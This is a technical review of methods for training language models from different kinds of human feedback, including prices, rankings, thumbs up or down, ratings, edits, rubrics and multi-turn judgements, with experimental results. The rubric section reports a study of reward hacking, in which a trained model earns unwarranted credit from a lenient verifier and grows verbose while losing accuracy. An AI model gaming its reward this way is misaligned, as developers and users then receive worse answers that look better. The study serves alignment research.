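Whitfill and Slocum suggest measuring the strength of a preference directly, by asking how much a person would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The payments were hypothetical. The labellers reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer.

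The prices look sensible. One labeller valued a real list of data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, while the difference between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), minimises the squared difference between the DPO margin and the stated price. If the price is 3, the loss is lowest when the margin is exactly 3. Ordinary DPO rewards a wider margin on every pair, however trivial the improvement.

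In the most direct test, labellers compared two models that differed on just three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. CDPO, which uses prices, favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, while DPO, which counts wins, did so in 83%. The two methods gave the same answer in all but 48 cases. Prices clearly helped in those 48, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (ties counted as right for both).

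A second experiment used a reward model to label pairs from UltraFeedback and to score the trained models. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. This gain is probably close to a best case, because the labels were exact score differences from the same reward model that did the scoring.

The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the real prices. The first five rows below give the share of held-out pairs on which each model produced the preferred response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which cases were important, substantive or stylistic.

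| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Substantive differences | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The pattern is consistent with CDPO giving up some style to gain substance, but the gains are small and the results have no error estimates.

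Using prices also requires assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that value is proportional to money, and they divide each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of those prices. This division makes prices comparable across labellers but treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall. A labeller may also put a lower price on correct medical advice than the patient who needs it would.

A coarser option is to ask whether the winner is slightly better or much better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference used these strength labels to shift the Bradley–Terry margin or to weight each pair in the loss. Whitfill and Slocum object that the steps on a graded scale have no fixed size, so the developer still has to decide how many "slightly better" judgments count as much as one "much better".

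### When groups disappear into an average

Suppose half the population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones, equally strongly. If a person from the first half picks the longer answer in a pair with probability p, a person from the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. Every pair therefore splits 50–50 on average, just as it would if nobody cared about length. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this argument to show that if each person labels only one pair, no amount of data can reveal the mix of tastes.

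Adding a third answer fixes this. Suppose each person chooses between a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step up in length raises or lowers their score for the answer by 2. People who like long answers and people who like short ones both pick the medium answer 12% of the time, so the overall shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third.

Chidambaram and colleagues take their general result from econometrics. If an unlimited number of people each make one three-way choice, researchers can work out how common each taste is, but not which person holds it. This requires that rewards are linear in known features, that those features vary enough between answers, that extreme tastes are rare enough, and that people's tastes don't affect which prompts and answers they see.

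Raheja and Pochhi overstate this result when they say it shows that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that one person's choices between enough varied pairs reveal that person's tastes, although the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. A developer who records which labeller made each choice therefore keeps information that an anonymous dataset loses.

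Their algorithm, EM-DPO, estimates how likely each labeller is to belong to each type, trains a separate model for each type with those probabilities as weights, then repeats both steps. They tested it on simulated users who each made a single choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the opposed personalities predicted 58% of choices correctly. With two-way choices, the figures were 52% and 55%. Models trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices left most of the gap between two-way choices and known types. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so better identification of types may not explain all of the gain.

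Learning which tastes go together may help more in offering variety than in predicting choices. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a standard model where tastes follow a bell curve, we cannot learn from choices between two options whether people who like one option tend to like another, but we can from choices of the best of three. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, using these correlations improved predictions only modestly. But it changed the best menu of two kinds of sushi from two kinds of tuna, which appeal to much the same people, to tuna and sea urchin.

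Losing the strength of preferences is also a problem when different types of user disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user, and that nobody can learn this average from anonymous preferences. DPO instead follows the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives. For example, if 60% of people prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, the average reward favours B by 2.2. But about 57% of labels favour A, so DPO ranks A higher.

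Even a developer who knows the groups has to decide how to weigh them. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any group instead of maximising the average. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own model. With simulated labellers based on opinion polls in four countries, their method cut the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Developers can't settle which goal is right by changing the format of feedback, because the choice is a question about fairness.

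### Preferences that go in circles

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's are consistent, as in the earlier example of three labellers. An individual's preferences can also form a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found conflicts between qualities in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, although a conflict doesn't have to produce a cycle.

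Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid scores altogether. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Let P(π beats π′) be the average of this probability when one answer comes from policy π and the other from π′. The aim is to choose π to

maximise the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

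This is a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the policy most likely to beat it. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching, and no other policy beats the solution more than half the time. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal majorities, as in rock-paper-scissors, the solution gives each answer a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution represents a varied population better than a reward model does. Their example has three types of people, each of whom has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a Bradley–Terry fit puts answer 1 slightly ahead, so maximising reward means always giving answer 1. The Nash solution gives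 answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%.

The contrast is smaller in practice because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, RLHF would give the three answers about 45%, 23% and 32% of the time. The Nash guarantee also does little for minorities when there is no cycle. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the solution without a penalty is to always give A. The game also counts only how often an answer wins, so, like ordinary comparisons, it ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

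To find the solution, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength τ, which makes the equilibrium unique, and use an algorithm called Nash-MD. With a step size η, each round goes as follows:

1. Build an opponent between the current policy and the reference model, by multiplying π(y) to the power 1 − ητ by π_ref(y) to the power ητ and rescaling.
2. Estimate each answer's chance of beating an answer from this opponent.
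3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by exp(η × that chance), and rescale to get the new policy.

The mixed opponent keeps training stable. A policy that trains only against itself can circle the solution, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the solution and the policy after T rounds is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). If τ is 0.1, about 8,000 rounds bring it below 0.1. The proof covers exact updates to a table of probabilities, which the version for language models approximates with gradient steps. Raheja and Pochhi mention a later method, EGPO, that also converges to the equilibrium.

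The main drawback of using a preference model instead of a reward model is the extra computation. Each training step needs an answer from the opponent as well as one from the model being trained, and comparing 25 answers with one another takes 300 runs of a preference model, while scoring them takes 25 runs of a reward model. But the preference model should stay useful for longer. A perfectly trained preference model doesn't depend on which answers people happened to compare, whereas a reward model's best-fitting scores do when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, so they can go out of date as the policy changes.

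The experiments are encouraging but preliminary. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by Google's PaLM 2, the best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play beat the same RLHF model 49% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair because the two methods relied on different learned models. A better score on summaries also isn't evidence that cycles were the problem.

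### Ranking several answers

Asking people to rank K answers collects more information per prompt. The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all K answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the answers in ranked order are y₁ to y_K, the likelihood is the product, for k from 1 to K, of

exp(r(y_k)) / [exp(r(y_k)) + exp(r(y_{k+1})) + … + exp(r(y_K))]

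With only two answers (K = 2), the Plackett–Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 0.49.

InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss on each. These pairs aren't independent. Three separate comparisons of three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, but a ranking can produce only the other six. Once a labeller has put A above B and B above C, the result for A and C is fixed, yet the loss includes it as if it were new evidence.

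*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares splitting rankings of K answers into pairs with fitting the full ranking likelihood, assuming that rewards are linear in known features and labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model. Both methods converge to the true reward, but the full likelihood gives more precise estimates with enough data. The paper's error bounds for limited data are better for splitting when K is large, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis of the full likelihood.

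The loss of precision is small in simple cases. If all the answers are equally good, splitting rankings into pairs takes about 4% more rankings to match the precision of the full likelihood with three answers, and 12% more with seven. Treating the pairs as independent does more harm to confidence intervals, which should be about 1.6 times as wide with seven answers. The difference would grow with longer rankings, but Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options.

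Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would rank every set of answers identically and still want different models. Plackett–Luce can estimate gaps between scores, but only if we assume, as with Bradley–Terry, that people's errors are the same size everywhere.

Rankings don't solve the problem of cycles either. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a person with circular preferences has to break the circle somewhere to give one. With rankings from a group, a developer can see when a cycle comes from people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. But one Plackett–Luce score per answer still cannot represent the cycle, and the developer needs something like the Nash objective to decide what to do about it.

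Rankings help most with hidden groups, if the developer keeps each ranking whole and fits a model that allows for several types of people. Splitting pooled rankings into anonymous pairs loses this advantage. In the example with short, medium and long answers, choices on every pair would again split 50–50.

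## How can a model learn from ratings, single verdicts, edits and written criticism?

Comparisons and rankings need at least two answers to the same prompt, but a person using a chatbot normally sees only one. They can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, score the answer, correct its text or explain what is wrong with it. Such feedback is often easier to get than a comparison, and some of it carries more information. But it is also affected by factors such as a hard prompt or a strict labeller, which cancel out in a comparison when they affect both answers equally. Much of the work on these formats addresses this problem.

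### Thumbs up or thumbs down

DPO can't use a lone verdict, because its loss needs the difference between two log-ratios. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the second answer with a reference point. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some baseline. If r is the answer's log-ratio, log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the loss is

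1 − σ(β × (r − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up

1 − σ(β × (z − r)) for an answer with a thumbs-down

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, z is 2 and an answer has a log-ratio of 12. The loss is about 0.27 if people liked the answer and 0.73 if they didn't. The developer can multiply either loss by a constant, for example when thumbs-downs are much more common than thumbs-ups.

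Computing z properly requires sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. Training treats z as a constant, so z changes the size of an update but not its direction. Updates are largest for answers whose log-ratio is near z and shrink as the log-ratio moves away from z in either direction. KTO therefore learns little from a liked answer that is very unlikely under the policy, which helps if the label was a mistake but hurts if the answer was good and hard to learn.

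Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did at least as well as DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With Mistral-7B, KTO beat the dataset's own target answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. KTO still scored 63% when trained on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The error margins are nearly four points, so the differences between these scores may be noise, but matching DPO with so much less data is impressive.

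However, Ethayarajh and colleagues derived these thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from preference pairs, marking each winner as good and each loser as bad. Even when an answer was used without its pair, its label came from a comparison with another answer to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty didn't affect it. Real users may well approve a mediocre answer to an easy question and reject a good attempt at a hard one.

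Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, handle difficulty explicitly. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), goes back to the first step of the DPO derivation, where an answer's reward equals β times its log-ratio plus β log Z. With two answers the last term cancels. With one answer it stays, so DRO trains a second network, V, to estimate it for each prompt. The loss is half the average of

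(reward − V(prompt) − β × log-ratio)²

In the earlier example with two possible answers and β at 0.5, the correct V is about 0.25. Subtracting V from the reward of 1 gives 0.75, which is 0.5 times that answer's log-ratio of 1.51. Subtracting it from the reward of 0 gives −0.25, which is 0.5 times −0.49. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has only one minimum, at the best policy and the correct V, if the data covers every answer the reference model could give. For a thumbs-up, the reward is 1.

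The DRO experiments used UltraFeedback and T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, acting as judge, chose DRO's answers over KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. But DRO trained on numerical ratings, while KTO trained only on whether each rating was above the batch average, so some of DRO's lead may come from the richer labels rather than from V. Training a second network also makes DRO more complex than DPO, and *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) proposes a version without one.

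### Ratings and the people who give them

A regression reward model learns to predict a person's rating by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the actual rating. Its scores keep the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can use them to discard every answer below 3 out of 4. Bradley–Terry scores can't be used this way because they have no fixed zero.

Ratings are hard to learn from because people use scales differently. A strict labeller might give a good answer 3, while a lenient one gives a mediocre answer 4, and a regression model would then learn that the mediocre answer is better. Either labeller would have preferred the good answer if they had compared the two directly. The usual fix is to subtract each labeller's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. This works if all labellers saw answers of similar quality, but it would inflate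 the scores of bad answers if a labeller happened to receive only bad ones.

Annotators can score the same pair of answers inconsistently. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings of answers shown one at a time with their ratings of the same answers shown side by side. The two sets disagreed about the order in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties probably account for part of this, since equal scores are common on a seven-point scale, but the paper suggests that annotators attend to different qualities when they see answers together.

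*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) removes the scale altogether by replacing an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. The quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so the total Z that DRO has to learn can be calculated exactly as β × (exp(1/β) − 1). With β at 0.1, an answer must beat about 77% of the reference model's answers before training makes it more likely, and the best answers become about ten times as likely.

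An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method (QRPO) on one dataset scored 50.6% on AlpacaEval, against 47.7% with DPO and 49.2% with SimPO. When trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 49.8% with QRPO, 39.4% with DPO and 47.0% with SimPO. With a Mistral model, QRPO roughly matched the best alternative. On the first dataset, however, QRPO estimated quantiles from a single reference answer per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1, which is just the outcome of a comparison with one other answer. These results therefore don't show that absolute scores are better than comparisons. QRPO also needs a scorer to rate the reference model's answers, which is easy with a reward model but much harder with people.

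Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made the best controlled comparison of the two formats in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw two answers to a prompt, rated each on five qualities, then chose the better one, stated how much better it was and wrote down why. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

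| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices written as text, without reasons | 90.0 |
| Choices written as text, with reasons | 88.1 |

Ratings and strength-weighted choices did about equally well, and using both did slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The formats overlap heavily, since the difference between two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the choice. But when two answers got the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a winner 45.5% of the time, information missing from the ratings.

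The comparison doesn't show which format makes better use of an annotator's time. Every annotator rated both answers before choosing between them, so the choices benefited from the rating. The researchers also dropped from the preference data any pairs on which annotators split evenly or disagreed widely.

### What does an edit mean?

When a user corrects a drafted email before sending it, the developer has both the original and the final text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such pairs.

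- *Demonstration.* The model imitates the edited text through SFT. This assumes that the user finished the job.
- *Preference.* The edited text beats the original, and DPO trains on the pair. This assumes that users tend to change worse text into better text, even if the result is still far from ideal.
- *Cost.* A model learns to predict how many tokens the user will change, and reinforcement learning minimises that number. This assumes that the amount of editing measures how bad the answer was.

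The three readings of an edit can easily conflict. Suppose a user corrects the date in a rambling email and sends it. Treated as a demonstration, the edited email teaches the model to ramble. Treated as a preference, the edit isolates the wrong date, but DPO can make both answers less likely when they are nearly identical. Treated as a cost, the edit implies that the original was almost perfect, because only one token changed. Rewriting the whole email to sound warmer would produce a far higher cost, even though the change is a matter of taste.

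Misra and colleagues prove guarantees that reflect these differences. Their bound for SFT contains an error that more data can't remove. This error is larger if the starting model is far from ideal, and smaller if users are likely to write the ideal answer outright. The bound for DPO has no such error, but it depends on the data covering the relevant answers well. Learning from cost works best if the cost is simple to predict and the starting model already gives good answers fairly often.

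In the experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote summaries and emails, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. In some training sets, the simulated user edited every answer to satisfy all its preferences, while in others it made only some of these edits. At test time it always made all of them. The table gives the number of token changes divided by the answer's length, so lower is better.

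| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT helped little unless the edits were complete, as the theory predicts. DPO was less sensitive to whether edits were complete, but it produced repetitive text that the researchers had to cut off. The combined loss did far better on summaries, probably because the SFT term keeps the edited text likely, but it gained almost nothing on emails with partial edits. The method in the last row trains all three models and then, over 200 test requests, increasingly uses whichever one needs the fewest corrections.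 It was never the best in any column, but was always within about 0.08 of the best.

Misra and colleagues did not test learning from the amount of editing, because it is hard to implement. But they measured success by it, so they already use the third reading in their evaluation. A model could score well by writing text that users don't bother to fix. The experiments also need repeating with people, who may stop editing when they run out of patience.

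### Turning criticism into a number

A doctor might write that an answer about a drug gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction. This criticism is more informative than a low score, but training needs a target or a number, so the developer has to convert the criticism into one or the other.

A developer can give the criticism to a language model and ask it to revise the answer. The revision can then be used as a demonstration, or as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original, with the same ambiguities as a human edit. The developer also has to trust the model to fix the stated problem without adding others.

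Another method is to penalise only the words at fault. If a 200-token answer contains one false sentence of 10 tokens, training on a thumbs-down makes all 200 tokens less likely, while a token-level penalty targets the 10. This requires criticism that points to specific words in the answer, so it doesn't work for an omission such as the missing drug interaction.

A reward model can also learn to write criticism before giving its verdict. Wang and colleagues trained a model this way on the annotators' reasons, and it scored 88.1, against 90.0 for one trained only on the choices. They suggest that the model implicitly finds better reasons than people write down, but caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations. Some developers collect reasons but don't train on them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026),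 16 annotators justified each choice in one to three sentences, but these justifications were used only for quality control.

Most recent work converts standards into a rubric, a weighted checklist for each prompt. A language model called the verifier decides whether the answer meets each item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

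reward = (weights of good items met + weights of bad items avoided) / total weight

For the drug question, the rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for the interaction and 2 for not telling the patient to double a missed dose. An answer that omits only the interaction scores 7/10. Experts can write rubrics, but often a model does. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a reference answer and asks it for items labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Model-written rubrics are very cheap. In *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, preparing a rubric cost about $0.013 per image, while a human-written caption costs $5 to $10.

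Training with a rubric depends on the rubric's items adding up to quality and on the verifier applying them correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both assumptions by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in the medical run and 65% by the end. The verifier typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating something implied as stated. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

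A better verifier did not fix the rubric itself. After medical training with the stronger verifier, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Such criteria are much easier to write than a list of every way an answer could go wrong.

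The trained model did keep improving on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. This is only partly reassuring, because about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards responses for including things. The judges without a rubric were language models too, so doctors might rank the two models differently.

### Which format gives the most per hour?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this with experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in three pairs.

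| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement (minutes) | 4.73 | 1.92 |
| Judgements that put the intended better answer first (%) | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |

In an hour, the lawyers could therefore make about 31 comparisons or assign 13 rubric scores, and the comparisons recovered the intended order far better. But the answers intended to be better were also longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, the results suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, or the lawyers may have used it as a shortcut, which would also explain their speed. The low score for rubrics could be due to these particular rubrics.

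Yang and colleagues did not train any models on the judgements, and they cite earlier work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. A format that is worse for ranking three answers might still be better for training, because it shows what to change. None of these studies compares models trained on feedback that took the same amount of annotator time in each format. KTO's experiments use the same source data for each format but do not equalise the labour, and Wang and colleagues' annotators used every format on the same task.

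The missing experiment would start with one model and one pool of prompts. Researchers would randomly assign labellers to give thumbs, ratings, comparisons, edits, written criticism or rubric scores. They would pay for the same number of hours in each group, including time spent on reading, labeller training and writing rubrics. They would then train a copy of the model on each dataset, using the best available method for that format. The test shouldn't rely only on comparisons, since that could favour the model trained on them. Experts could count factual errors, for example, and new users could try to complete real tasks with each model.

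The experiment would need to test several amounts of labelling time, because the format that works best with 10 hours may not be the best with 1,000. It should also include a group of labellers who give feedback in two formats at once. Labellers spend most of their time on a long answer reading it, so someone who has already compared two reports can probably rate them in little extra time.

### Combining formats

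Developers commonly combine signals by adding them with fixed weights. *V-Rubrics* (2026), for example, multiplies the reward for a correct final answer by α and the rubric score by 1 − α, and a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit from both. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which rubric rewards and automatically checked rewards together beat either alone. But someone has to choose the weights, and so decide how much each signal counts relative to the other. Training on one format after another, as Wang and colleagues did, makes this choice less obvious but doesn't remove it, because the length of the second stage then acts as the weight.

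A statistical model can estimate the exchange rate instead, if all the formats reflect one hidden score r. It needs a separate description of how each format depends on that score:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- A user gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(c × (r(y) − t)), where t is the user's threshold and c measures how consistently the user applies it.
- A rating is a + b × r(y) plus random noise, where a and b describe how that labeller uses the scale.

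Training would fit r and all these constants together by maximum likelihood. The comparisons set the unit for r, and the noise in each format determines how much weight that format gets. If two labellers use the scale identically but one has twice the standard deviation of noise, the noisier labeller's ratings get a quarter of the weight of the other's. Some people or answers need to appear in more than one format so that the model can learn how the scales relate.

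The weak point is the assumption that every format measures a single hidden score, r. If casual users reward a pleasant tone and expert raters reward accuracy, no conversion between the two formats is correct. The model would treat a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down verdicts as independent evidence about r, and they would outweigh ten thousand expert ratings. Collecting more verdicts would not help, because the error is systematic. The developer could check for this by asking careful judges to assess a small random sample of the same answers, and give less weight to any format that consistently disagrees with them. Someone still has to decide what those judges should value, so when formats measure different things, the conversion between them is partly a value judgement that more data cannot settle.

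## How can a judgement on a whole conversation train each reply in it?

Every form of feedback discussed so far applies to a single reply. In a conversation, a reply also affects what the user says next, so it can be better or worse than it seems when read alone. People can judge the whole conversation instead, but then one judgement has to train every reply in it.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

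In the usual formal description, the state, s, is the whole transcript up to and including the user's latest message, and the policy chooses a reply, y. The user then sends another message, whose probability depends on both s and y, and the longer transcript becomes the next state. The conversation receives a single judgement at the end.

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job. The assistant can write a generic letter at once or ask what the job is. A rater gives the letter 0.6 and the question 0.4. But the final result of the conversation is worth, on average, 0.5 if it starts with the letter and 0.9 if it starts with the question. If the starting model does each half the time and β is 0.1, training on the ratings would cut the share of questions to 12%, and training on the final results would raise it to 98%.

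In reinforcement learning, the 0.5 and 0.9 are called Q-values. Q(s, y) is the average final score if the assistant gives reply y in state s and then follows its policy to the end. Raters can't see Q-values. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that it is very hard to know whether a question was the better choice without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response.

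Some multi-turn tests don't include this problem. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static tests, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the model's reply changes the next message. A model gains nothing by asking a good clarifying question on a static test, because the next message is the same whatever it asks.

### Why DPO doesn't carry over directly

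A common shortcut treats the final reply as the answer and everything before it as the prompt, so training never credits an early question for a good ending. The earlier turns also come from whichever model produced the dataset, whereas in use the policy continues from its own replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch covariate shift. It is a form of the coverage problem, and it compounds with each reply. If training makes each of four replies twice as likely, the policy reaches the resulting transcript 16 times as often as before.

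Another idea is to apply DPO to whole conversations by adding up the log-ratios of all the assistant's replies. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive what this leaves out. Let V(s) be the value of a state before the assistant replies. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, every reply satisfies

β × log-ratio of y = Q(s, y) − V(s)

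Before the last turn, Q(s, y) is the average of V over the messages the user might send next. Adding the equations for all the turns gives

final score = β × (sum of log-ratios) + V(first state) + luck

The luck term is the sum, over the user's messages, of how much better or worse each one left the conversation than the average message would have. When two conversations start from the same prompt, V(first state) cancels, as Z did in ordinary DPO, but the luck term remains, and summed DPO leaves it out.

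The omission can reverse what the model learns. Suppose an immediate answer always leads to a score of 0. A clarifying question leads to a score of 8 if the user engages with it, which happens a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise. The question scores 1.25 on average, which is better than the immediate answer. But under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins almost every comparison when the user engages and only 27% when the user doesn't, so it wins 45% overall. If the assistant has no further choices to make, summed DPO therefore makes the question less likely.

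Luck is zero if the assistant's words determine the other party's message. This is usually true when the other party is a program that runs the assistant's code, and Xiong and colleagues designed their multi-turn DPO for that case. The method needs pairs of complete attempts at a problem, and its loss excludes the program's output. Training with it raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school maths and from 46.1% to 51.2% on harder problems. Xiong and colleagues say the loss is biased for chats with people. They suggest training a second network to estimate V and correcting each pair for luck, but leave this to future work.

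In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the objective instead. Their method, DMPO, replaces the penalty on each reply with one on how often the policy reaches each combination of state and reply. It also adjusts for length, since the preferred and rejected attempts can have different numbers of turns. These changes let the troublesome normalising term cancel. DMPO did well on three sets of agent tasks, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would do in conversations with people.

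### Predicting the difference between two futures

Gao and colleagues deal with luck by averaging it out. Their method, REFUEL, repeats these steps:

1. Let the current policy converse with a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. Sample two replies, y and y′, and continue the conversation to its end after each.
3. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.
4. Train the policy to minimise

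(β × [log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′] − [score after y − score after y′])²

The log-ratios here compare the new policy with the one that generated the data. Minimising a squared error moves a prediction towards the average of its targets. In the example with scores of 8 and −1, the targets vary widely but average 1.25, so training makes the question more likely.

The guarantee compares REFUEL with any other policy that the training data covers. With H turns and T rounds of training, at least one of the policies produced along the way falls short of that policy by at most an amount of order

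H/√T + H × √(C_s × C_y × ε)

where ε is the average squared prediction error. C_s and C_y are the largest factors by which the other policy reaches a state, or gives a reply, more often than the training policy does. If both are 10 and ε is 0.0001, the second part is 0.5 for a five-turn conversation, ignoring constants. As the earlier factor of 16 suggests, C_s can easily grow exponentially with the number of turns, so the guarantee weakens quickly in long conversations.

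In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. The table gives win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4. The first three rows are for models trained with REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of loss.

| Replies trained | Earlier turns from | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 5 (%) | Average of all five (%) |
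|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Dataset | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last only | Current policy | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn | Dataset | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn (REFUEL) | Current policy | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

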